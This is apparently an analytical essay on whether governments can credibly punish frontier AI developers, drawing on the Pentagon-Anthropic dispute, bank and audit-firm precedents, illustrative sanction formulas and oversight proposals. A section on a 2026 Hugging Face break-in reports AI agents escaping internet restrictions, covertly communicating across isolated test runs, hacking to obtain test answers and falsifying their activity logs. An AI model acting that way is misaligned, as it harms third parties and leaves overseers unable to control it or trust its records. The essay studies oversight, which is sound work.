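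Even so, the move took more than half a year. The 180 days in the first removal order ended on 2 September. Eight days later, about a tenth of the Pentagon's classified AI work still used Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish by October. Until then, the military was relying on a product it had officially called a security risk, for part of that time during a war.

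If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the Pentagon would have had three main options. It could have accepted Anthropic's terms, used weaker AI, or tried to compel the company through the Defense Production Act. Accepting the terms would have given a private company more influence over military policy, while compulsion would have brought the company under government control. A sole developer therefore has a strong bargaining position only while the state chooses to negotiate rather than use compulsion.

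When there are several developers, one that refuses the government's terms mostly removes itself from the work without stopping it. Suppose each rival has an independent 50% chance of accepting terms that one developer has refused. With six developers, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the other five accepts. With two developers the chance is 50%, and with one it is zero. The odds are the same whether the refusal protects the public or only the company's profits.

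Competition keeps a developer from dictating terms to the state, but it also makes it harder for a developer to stop the state from misusing AI. Forethought hopes that several projects would provide independent centres of power. In this case, the Pentagon could get around one developer by going to another. Several developers could block a misuse only if all of them refused to help.

Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* reports that dozens of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Their employers still supplied the replacements. OpenAI reached a deal that Anthropic had been unable to get, but whether OpenAI's amended agreement gave much the same protection as Anthropic's terms depends on its wording and on who interprets it.

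Punishing one developer may also make the others more compliant. If the blacklist raised each rival's chance of accepting the Pentagon's terms from 50% to 80%, the Pentagon would have an 80% chance of finding a replacement even with only one rival to ask. Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that all contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

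Anthropic could refuse partly because it had other customers. In the week after the ban, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, by the company's count, and Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. A developer that earned most of its income from the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse. A developer's independence therefore depends on the number of buyers as well as the number of developers.

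The dispute is only indirect evidence about safety oversight. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and it punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions, not for a dangerous failure. The dispute suggests that the American government will impose a heavy penalty on a frontier developer when it is angry enough and can buy elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a regulator would do the same over a safety problem, particularly at a company on good terms with the White House.

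### The White House and CAISSI

The White House handles the government's different interests in AI developers, and it now has closer ties to CAISSI. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

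In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about informal reporting to a White House office, which fits this account. The AP story, which ABC News carried, also reports turnover in CAISI's leadership. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director, and someone holding both jobs is poorly placed to refuse a request from the White House.

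The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, his AI task force, and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the risks. It also said Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in AI for Americans' benefit. The published parts of the statement neither confirmed nor denied the new reporting arrangement.

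If this arrangement distorted CAISI's work, the government would be influencing the overseer, and a developer might benefit without lobbying anyone. A president who wanted American companies to stay ahead of China could ask the centre to delay an embarrassing finding, or one who was fighting with a developer could ask for an unflattering finding. Nobody has shown that either has happened, and the evidence for the informal arrangement comes from two anonymous sources.

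Closer ties to the White House could also help CAISI, which can't compel developers to do anything. Developers might cooperate more readily if they thought the president cared about the results. There may be an ordinary administrative reason for the change, since Cairncross's office has an obvious use for tests of models' hacking abilities and an official told The Information about coordination problems.

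Publishing the results would make interference easier to spot. The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. If an official softened one carmaker's results, rivals and outside engineers could challenge them. CAISSI no longer publishes its reports, and in August Congress began asking why. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the centre holds six developers to the same standard.

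Equal treatment is especially hard to assume when the White House deals closely with each of those developers. On 29 September, the deadline for removing Anthropic's software from military networks, Anthropic signed the president's safety accord. It was still fighting the administration in court, and CAISSI was supposed to test its models without regard to any of this.

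## When a developer is too important to punish

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because OpenAI and Google could take over most of its work. A regulator would have a harder choice if it found a serious danger at a developer nobody could replace. A company is indispensable when losing it would harm the state or the economy so much that officials don't use heavy penalties against it.

A developer that expects such leniency can discount the threat of a penalty. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves it $100 million, the penalty is $1 billion, and the overseer has a 50% chance of finding out. If the overseer would then impose the penalty 80% of the time, the developer's expected loss is $400 million, so it keeps the safeguard. If the overseer would impose it only 10% of the time, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and the developer comes out ahead by skipping the safeguard. Tripling the penalty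 would raise that expected loss to $150 million, enough to deter the developer, but it would probably also make the overseer even more reluctant to impose it.

### A test of credibility

A credible sanction is a penalty that the overseer would in fact impose, because its benefit exceeds its cost to the public. Suppose an overseer is considering suspending all of one developer's services for a few months. With N developers of equal size, the suspension is credible if

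D > V(1 − a)/N

D is the suspension's deterrent benefit, meaning the value of preventing future misconduct. V is the value of all frontier AI services over those months, and a is the share of the lost service that rivals can supply.

Suppose V is 100, D is 15 and a is 0.5. With six developers, the public loses about 8, so the overseer would go ahead. With two, the public loses 25, so the overseer wouldn't. With one developer there are no rivals, so a is zero and the loss is 100.

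Fewer rivals have less spare capacity, so the assumption that they can always replace half of the lost service is generous. If all developers are the same size and each can expand by 10%, five rivals can together replace half of what a sixth supplied, but a single rival can replace only a tenth.

| Developers | Loss if rivals replace half | Loss if each rival can expand by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
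| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

With a deterrent benefit of 15, suspension stops being credible when the number of developers falls to three under the first assumption and to four under the second. All these numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the remaining developers' spare computing power matters as well as how many there are.

Market share matters too. Suppose one of six developers had 40% of the market and rivals could replace half of its service. Suspending it would remove 20% of the market's service, so the overseer would not punish it even though it had five competitors.

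### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

A criminal charge can destroy a company before any court has punished it, as American prosecutors learned in 2002. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. After the Justice Department indicted Andersen for obstruction of justice, the firm lost its clients and closed, according to The New York Sun's *KPMG Set To Pay $456M To Avoid Prosecution*. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

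That August the Justice Department charged KPMG, one of the four large firms left, with conspiracy. KPMG admitted to a tax shelter fraud that had produced at least $11 billion in phony losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in taxes, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge at the end of 2006 if the firm met their conditions, which included paying $456 million, closing two of its tax practices and accepting a government-appointed monitor. KPMG complied, and a judge dismissed the charge, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reports.

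Gonzales (2005) said in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales* that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. Accounting Today's *KPMG settles tax shelter case* reported that a guilty verdict would have barred KPMG from working with public clients. Those clients would have had only three other large firms to choose from. Weil (2005) thought in *KPMG to Pay $456 Million In Settlement on Tax Shelters* that an indictment alone would have meant "almost certain death" for the firm.

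This looks like leniency toward an indispensable firm, but there are other possible explanations. Gonzales didn't mention the number of accounting firms, and concern for innocent employees could protect a large employer even in an industry with fifty firms. Prosecutors also had reason to be cautious after losing the Andersen case in the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice presented deferred prosecution as a way to secure admissions, cooperation and reforms.

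KPMG's cooperation is the least convincing of these reasons. Half of the $456 million was for taxes that the government could no longer collect because KPMG had been slow to hand over documents. The New York Sun reported that KPMG kept fighting after two of its rivals had settled for $20 million or less. The other reasons are hard to separate because Andersen's collapse both alarmed prosecutors and removed one of KPMG's competitors.

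### HSBC

Failures at the British bank HSBC let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American arm. HSBC also disguised payments for customers in Iran, Cuba and other countries under US sanctions. In December 2012 it admitted to breaking the law and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. The Justice Department deferred prosecution for five years and charged none of the bank's executives.

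Three months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some financial institutions had grown so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because charging them might damage the national or even the world economy. In May, after heavy criticism, he told a House committee that "banks are not too big to jail" and that people had misconstrued his earlier remark.

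*Too Big to Jail* (2016), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reconstructs the decision from Treasury emails. By September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. The agency that chartered HSBC's American bank said a plea would force it to consider a hearing on revoking the charter. British regulators replied that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster, and Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, sent the chairman of the Federal Reserve a similar warning. In November Holder offered HSBC a deferred prosecution instead.

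Before that, the Justice Department had asked the Treasury how a criminal case would affect the financial system. Prosecutors were in effect trying to estimate the right-hand side of the credibility test, but a Treasury official later testified that the Treasury had been unable to offer "any meaningful assessment". An overseer with no estimate of the damage will probably listen to whoever makes the most alarming prediction, and in this case that was the government of the bank's home country.

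The report has a political slant. Opposition party staff wrote it and published it in an election year, and the committee never adopted it. The Justice Department had refused to hand over its records, so much of the evidence consists of secondhand accounts from Treasury officials. The emails show that Justice Department leaders wanted to understand the consequences of a conviction before seeking one, but not that those consequences determined whether they prosecuted.

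Another explanation is that prosecutors lacked evidence. Holder's May testimony implied this, and emptywheel's *What about Loretta Lynch's Insinuation DOJ Didn't Have Enough Evidence* (2016) discusses a similar suggestion from his successor. HSBC's admissions make this explanation hard to believe for the bank itself. It is more plausible for individual executives, since a bank can break the law through the combined acts of many employees, none of whom knew enough to be guilty. Diplomacy may also have mattered, because the warnings came from an ally that thought the United States was treating British banks unfairly.

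HSBC was one of thousands of banks in the United States, but officials were afraid to punish it because so many of the others did business with it. A developer with several capable rivals could still become indispensable in the same way, through its ties to cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and hacking tests got around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. A UN panel found that no human directed their individual steps, according to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues. The agents communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, and when OpenAI wiped their message board, they built another within days. In July they attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*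 (2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, apparently to get the answers to a hacking test, and reached five customer datasets.

### Pauses, subpoenas and lawsuits

So far, only OpenAI has interrupted its own work, and it decided when each pause began and ended. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

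State officials moved quickly. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August (Slashdot, *Alabama Launches Investigation Into OpenAI's Hack of Hugging Face*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair business practices law, calling the company a public nuisance.

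California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, redacted emails and already public information (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

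Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI has published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and it complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. The maximum would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants binding orders to change how the company works, which may matter more than the fine.

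The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further than any other federal agency. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported its investigation of the two companies on 30 September. Two weeks later the commission sent both companies demands for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and that the commission plans to make top executives testify. By early December no federal agency had announced a penalty.

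### Why there has been no federal penalty

Federal hacking law is a poor fit for what happened. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made its access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not rely on the current law for a charge.

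Other lawyers think prosecutors have more room to bring charges. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity attorney, argues that only the first company whose agents broke into somebody's systems could say it didn't know this might happen. That argument would be stronger against the next developer than against OpenAI in July. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to companies that operate AI agents.

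California law has fewer gaps. Since January, a defendant there can't escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

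OpenAI is equally important to the economy whichever government brings the case, so the contrast between California and Washington suggests that the law matters. But the federal government also relies on OpenAI for classified military work, which gives it a reason for restraint that California doesn't have.

The delay is also normal. KPMG settled in 2005, two years after its fraud ended, and HSBC settled in 2012, two years after its money-laundering failures ended. OpenAI disclosed the break-in less than five months ago, and the FTC made its demands less than two months ago. An ordinary software company would probably not have faced a federal penalty by now either.

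The best explanation for the lack of a final penalty is therefore that too little time has passed, and the best explanation for the lack of a criminal charge is the wording of the law. Indispensability may still be having some effect, but neither outcome requires it. The Treasury emails about HSBC took more than three years to reach Congress, so officials could be having similar conversations about OpenAI now without the public knowing. An FTC finding of serious violations followed by a mild settlement would be stronger evidence that indispensability protects OpenAI, as would a federal prosecution of a small company for the same conduct.

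If all six developers committed the same violation, suspending them all at once would be one way to answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. But in the illustrative model the loss would be 100, because no rival would be left to take over. The deterrent benefit would be only 90, even if it were six times that of suspending one developer. Companies that commit the same violation at the same time can therefore be safe from punishment even when each of them is replaceable. The overseer could avoid this by suspending them one at a time, for a total loss of about 50.

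### Whether the government would rescue a developer

A developer can also become indispensable because of the money it owes. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a "federal backstop" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, hinting that the government might step in if the company ran into financial trouble. David Sacks said there would be no bailout, and Sam Altman retracted the idea. He wrote that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail", and other companies would keep serving customers.

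Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* compares OpenAI's ambitions with the position of the British East India Company in the 1770s. The company was failing, but Britain needed it for trade and to administer territory abroad, so the government propped it up with subsidies and protective laws. In return, Parliament began in 1773 to supervise how the company governed its possessions in India. A government can use a bailout to gain oversight if it sets conditions at the time.

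Leicht doubts that OpenAI mainly wants a bailout. The impression that the government would never let it fail is already useful, because it reassures investors and makes politicians nervous about withdrawing their support. Leicht also gives three reasons why a rescue might not come:

- Governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, not for their stock market value. The carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, a state that matters in elections, while OpenAI employs relatively few, mostly in California.
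- Other companies could take over the data centres and hire the engineers.
- AI is unpopular, so a bailout would be too.

The second reason is reassuring only if buyers still want data centres. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* quotes Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, who thinks a failure at OpenAI could halt perhaps half of the spending on AI chips and data centres. Chips also back billions of dollars in loans, so lenders would lose money as chip prices fell. Yet Singh doesn't expect the government to step in.

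A government that would let a developer go bankrupt might still hesitate to cause the bankruptcy. This contagion adds a second cost, C, to the credibility test, so a suspension is worthwhile only if D exceeds V(1 − a)/N + C. With six developers, the loss of service is about 8 and D is 15, so the suspension stops being credible once C passes 7. Competitors can't reduce C by serving the suspended company's customers, because C comes from unpaid debts and cancelled orders. An overseer worried about whether it can punish developers should therefore watch how much they borrow as well as how many there are.

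### Nationalising a failed developer

Schneier and Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Congress would supervise the research and product teams, which would become something like the national laboratories. Public bodies would run the computing operations like water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders would give executives and investors no golden parachute and would cut researchers' pay towards civil service levels.

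The plan is meant for commercial failure, but it would also make punishment more credible. If the government could keep a model running under new management, a ruinous fine would hurt the developer's shareholders without cutting off its users. Shareholders would then have a strong reason to care about safety.

Schneier and Sanders partly undermine their own plan by describing the leading models as near-commodities, with free competitors only a few months behind. If that is right, customers could switch fairly easily and there would be little need for a rescue. They could answer that every private developer has the same bad economics and might fail at the same time. Low pay is another weakness in the plan, because the best researchers could leave for whichever private companies survived.

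Public ownership would also worsen the conflict of interest that a government shareholding creates. Schneier and Sanders may well be right to expect Congress to be a stricter overseer than venture capitalists, but an agency that wanted to suspend a state-owned model might have no comparable private developer to turn to.

### Penalties that leave the service running

An overseer can punish a developer without closing it. A fine moves money from the company to the state while customers keep their service, so in principle it is a credible threat even against a monopoly. The difficulty is making the fine large enough to deter. KPMG earned $128 million in fees from its tax shelters and paid $456 million to settle. Counting only that settlement, the fraud would have looked profitable to the firm if it had put its chance of being caught below 28%. Rolling Stone cited an analyst who put HSBC's penalty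 at about five weeks of the bank's income.

Frontier developers may have even more to gain, since a company might expect reaching a major breakthrough first to be worth more than the EU's maximum fine. A fine also can't take more than the company is worth, and a large enough fine brings back the fear of bankruptcy. Fines therefore work well against late reports and skipped tests, but poorly against risks whose worst outcome would cost far more than the developer could pay.

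Personal liability harms the public even less, because a company can replace a convicted executive. By October 2005 prosecutors had indicted 19 individuals over the KPMG shelters, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment of 19 Individuals Filed in KPMG Criminal Tax Fraud Case* (2005). But the deal that spared the firm undermined the cases against its staff. A judge later dismissed the charges against 13 of the defendants because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees.

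Prosecutors charged nobody at HSBC, even though charging an executive would not have put the bank's charter at risk. Fear for the financial system therefore can't fully explain their decision.

In AI, the obstacle is finding the right person to hold responsible. Florida is trying to hold Altman personally liable for ChatGPT's alleged harm to consumers, in a lawsuit seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in is harder to assign because no human chose the target. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record a named person for every consequential decision before acting on it, including the standing instructions that agents follow. A prosecutor could then at least ask who approved the test environment and what warnings that person had seen. The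 record wouldn't prove a crime, but it would make it much harder for those involved to shift blame to a committee.

Limits on single models are probably the most useful of these options. Suppose an overseer withdraws a developer's newest model, and the previous version can do 80% of the same work. If each rival can expand by 10%, five rivals can fill the gap, so the public loses almost nothing. With two developers, the loss is 5, compared with 45 if the developer were suspended entirely. With only one developer, the loss is 20, compared with 100. Withdrawing one model deters less than a full suspension, but with two developers, a deterrent benefit of 6 would justify it.

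The public would have lost even less in the Hugging Face case, because the agents ran on experimental models in OpenAI's own tests. A regulator could have stopped those tests without interrupting ChatGPT. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, and its existing products could stay in use throughout. A few weeks of slower progress is much easier to bear than the sudden loss of a service, though officials might still object that a long halt would help China catch up.

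All of these penalties depend on the developer complying. When the Justice Department settled with HSBC, it reserved the right to prosecute the bank fully if it broke the agreement. But if a conviction was too dangerous in 2012, it would have been about as dangerous in 2014, and HSBC's lawyers could have recognized that. If there were six developers, a government could suspend one that defied it. If a sole developer ignored a fine and a court order, the government could jail its executives or take it over, but either way officials would have to be willing to run the company immediately or find someone who could.

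## How the effects combine and which rules change the result

The three steps of oversight combine into a short formula:

chance of a consequence = detection × willingness × credible sanction

Detection is the chance that an overseer finds the misconduct, and willingness is the chance that it decides to act once it knows. Credible sanction is the chance that an overseer that wants to act has a penalty worth the harm it would do to the public. With these definitions, the formula holds even when one step affects another, as when officials ignore a problem because they fear the harm that punishing it would do.

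Misconduct has consequences only if the overseer sees it, acts on it and has a usable penalty. The chances of these steps multiply, so one very weak step can keep the overall chance low even if the others are strong. Suppose an overseer saw everything a developer did, but acted on only 30% of the misconduct and had a usable penalty in only 10% of those cases. About 3% of misconduct would have consequences, and hiring more inspectors wouldn't raise that figure because the overseer already sees everything.

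### Six developers, three and one

| Developers | Detection | Willingness | Credible sanction | Chance of a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 3, with better rules | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

All these figures are illustrative. The detection column uses the share of the work that 60 staff could cover in the earlier staffing model, and assumes they find every problem in the work they cover and none elsewhere. The other two columns are guesses. Their values are lower when there are fewer developers, because overseers of few companies seem to prosecute less and because fewer rivals can replace a suspended service. Nobody has measured how much lower either should be.

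The table suggests that an overseer's priorities should change with the number of developers. With six developers, detection is the weakest step, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 lifts the result from 0.36 to 0.43. With one developer, the same ten-point increase leaves the result at about 0.03, because almost no penalty is credible.

The ranking of six developers above three is sensitive to the estimates. Three would rank higher if willingness were 0.77 instead of 0.65, or if detection with six were below 0.42. The low result for one developer is much less sensitive. Even with perfect detection, willingness and credible sanction would both have to reach 0.60 for one developer to match six. The 0.86 for detection is also probably too high, since it does not account for the extra complexity of one huge company or the loss of rivals who might expose it.

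Comparing three developers under better rules with six under the old ones is also a little unfair. In the example, the rules close 43% of the gap between willingness and certainty, and half of the equivalent gap for credible sanctions. If they did the same for six developers, the result would be 0.42, still slightly below the 0.46 for three. Good rules shrink the main disadvantages of having few developers while preserving the saving in staff. But this assumes the rules work as well with three developers as with six, and several of them don't.

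The formula also covers only a single act of misconduct, not the total. If every developer broke one rule a year, six developers would together get away with an average of 3.8 violations a year, and a sole developer with about one. The sole developer would have to break the rules about four times as often to get away with as many. It might do so, because each violation would have only a 3% chance of any consequence.

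### Who hires and pays the auditor

The best evidence for changing the rules comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Starting in 1996, plants with high pollution potential hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions, much as developers hire their own auditors under the White House accord. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

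In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants. Half the plants, chosen at random, had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random. These auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. Each of their readings had a 20% chance of an unannounced repeat by an independent agency, and in the second year their pay depended on their accuracy.

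Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Auditors were 80% less likely to file these false reports under the new one. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new terms than at those under the old, so the improvement didn't come from choosing better auditors. Pollution also fell, mainly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so their owners had the most to lose from an honest report. Better detection worked partly because the regulator backed it with a credible penalty.

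The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It does suggest that limiting how long an auditor can serve a company isn't enough by itself. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row and could decertify them for inaccurate reports, yet the old audits were still corrupt.

Random assignment is possible with six developers, but it gives an overseer little data. If the overseer repeated one in five of the six annual audits, it would repeat about one a year, far too few to tell which auditors are careless. It could instead repeat one in five of the individual tests within every audit.

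Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise want evaluators to be paid from a pool that all participating developers fund and an independent body runs. That body would also judge the developers' public answers about who controls their systems, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of its budget. The cap is sensible, but it is harder to meet when there are fewer developers. Six could fund the body equally at about 17% each. Three could supply at most 60%, leaving 40% to investors, who would also pay the levy. A sole developer could supply only 20%.

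### Overseers who check one another

Rotating individual inspectors gets harder as the number of developers falls, but another option is to rotate the agencies. Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal supervisors on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, compared how the two treated the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded them about twice as often. State supervisors then partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones.

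An early version of the research gave capture as one reason for the difference. By 2013, Agarwal and colleagues had found no support for corruption as an explanation, including supervisors' hope of a job in the industry. They attributed the leniency to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. An overseer can therefore be too lenient without doing anything improper, and nobody may notice until another overseer examines the same company.

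This kind of comparison is between overseers, so it works even with one developer. For example, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could take turns leading evaluations of the same developer's models and publish both sets of results. A developer might postpone awkward questions until the more lenient institute's turn, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that inconsistent supervision can delay corrective action.

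Several overseers could also work at the same time. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows in a theoretical model that splitting regulatory tasks and monitoring among several regulators can protect against capture. Each regulator has less discretion to do a company favours, and under some conditions competition between regulators makes corrupt bargains easier to prevent. However, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds in a related model that having two regulators reduces the profit a company can make from its private information but also makes the outcome less efficient.

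For AI, a lot depends on whether each overseer can act alone. If two overseers each have an independent 65% chance of acting on the same evidence, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. If both must agree, the chance of action is 42%. In the HSBC case, prosecutors recommended a guilty plea and other authorities then warned of the consequences. That looks like a system in which each authority has a veto.

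The 88% figure also depends on the assumption that no one can call off both overseers. This assumption is poor for two agencies under the same president but better for the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general. Leading the Future wants a national rulebook that overrides state laws, which would remove some of the overseers that the federal government can't restrain.

Too much duplication wastes scarce experts. If an overseer of three developers split its 60 staff into two agencies that examined exactly the same things, together they would cover a third of the work instead of two-thirds. Even with the greater willingness, the chance of a consequence would fall from 0.30 to 0.20. If the agencies shared their evidence and kept only the decision to act separate, the chance would rise to 0.41. But sharing all the evidence would expose both agencies to the same information capture,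 so a few of the most important checks may be worth duplicating.

### A seat for the public

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to prevent capture without losing the benefits of cooperation. They proposed giving a public-interest group three rights:

- It can see all the information available to the regulator.
- It takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company.
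- It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

The group could punish a company directly, or embarrass a regulator that failed to do so. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for its place to keep it honest. They call their case "purely theoretical". *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) presents a related model in which advocacy groups can challenge a regulator who sides with industry. How much these groups help depends on how effective they are as watchdogs.

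Critics doubt that the seat would go to anyone who speaks for the general public. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that the proposal underrates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that such arrangements need, at a minimum, local issues and groups willing to cooperate. Frontier AI isn't a local issue, and groups that want to halt it have little in common with groups that want cheaper access to it.

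Full access to information would also be dangerous here, because a regulator's files might describe how to steal a model or bypass its safeguards. The right to sue is easier to grant, and the nonprofit now suing OpenAI didn't need a seat at any negotiation to use it. Such a group doesn't buy AI from OpenAI or need its help with cyber defence, so it has less reason than the federal government to hold back. It may also have less reason to care how a penalty would harm everyone else, so a court would have to consider that harm.

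### Records, stops and clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures that would work inside a developer. The least demanding is a record of who made each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary, while an outside supervisor would see the full record, including the names of objectors, so a junior employee could object without the whole company knowing.

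AI agents would need a similar entry, because an agent keeps following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. A separate system would record what the agent did, because agents at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs.

The next measure is a supervisor inside each developer who can stop certain actions. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the access of an employee, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would add independent funding and the authority to halt any of the following:

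- a training run above a set amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a set level of capability
- the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment

Like the limits on single models described earlier, these stops would leave most services running. Such limited penalties matter because, as Ayres and Braithwaite explain, a regulator whose only penalty is too drastic to use can't deter anyone. It needs a range of penalties it can raise step by step, though it may rarely need the most severe. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, a group that included the central bank and the broadcasting regulator had enormous powers and almost never used them, although the data couldn't show whether those agencies achieved their aims.

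An overseer may also leave a power unused because it lacks the nerve to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The remaining measure is to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. The review could take longer than the build. The two figures are meant to show whether a developer is starting its next model while serious questions about the last one are still open. Each developer would say beforehand which checks it must finish before moving on. A developer could game the figures by counting build time from too late a date or by narrowing the review, so the supervisor would eventually measure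 both times itself.

One developer could publish its decision records and both figures without anyone's permission. The stops would need a contract and would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign didn't fall behind. That number would be easier to reach with three developers than with sixty. But each of the three could also block the agreement more easily by refusing to sign, and a contract can't bind a developer that leaves. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think lasting oversight will need a law.

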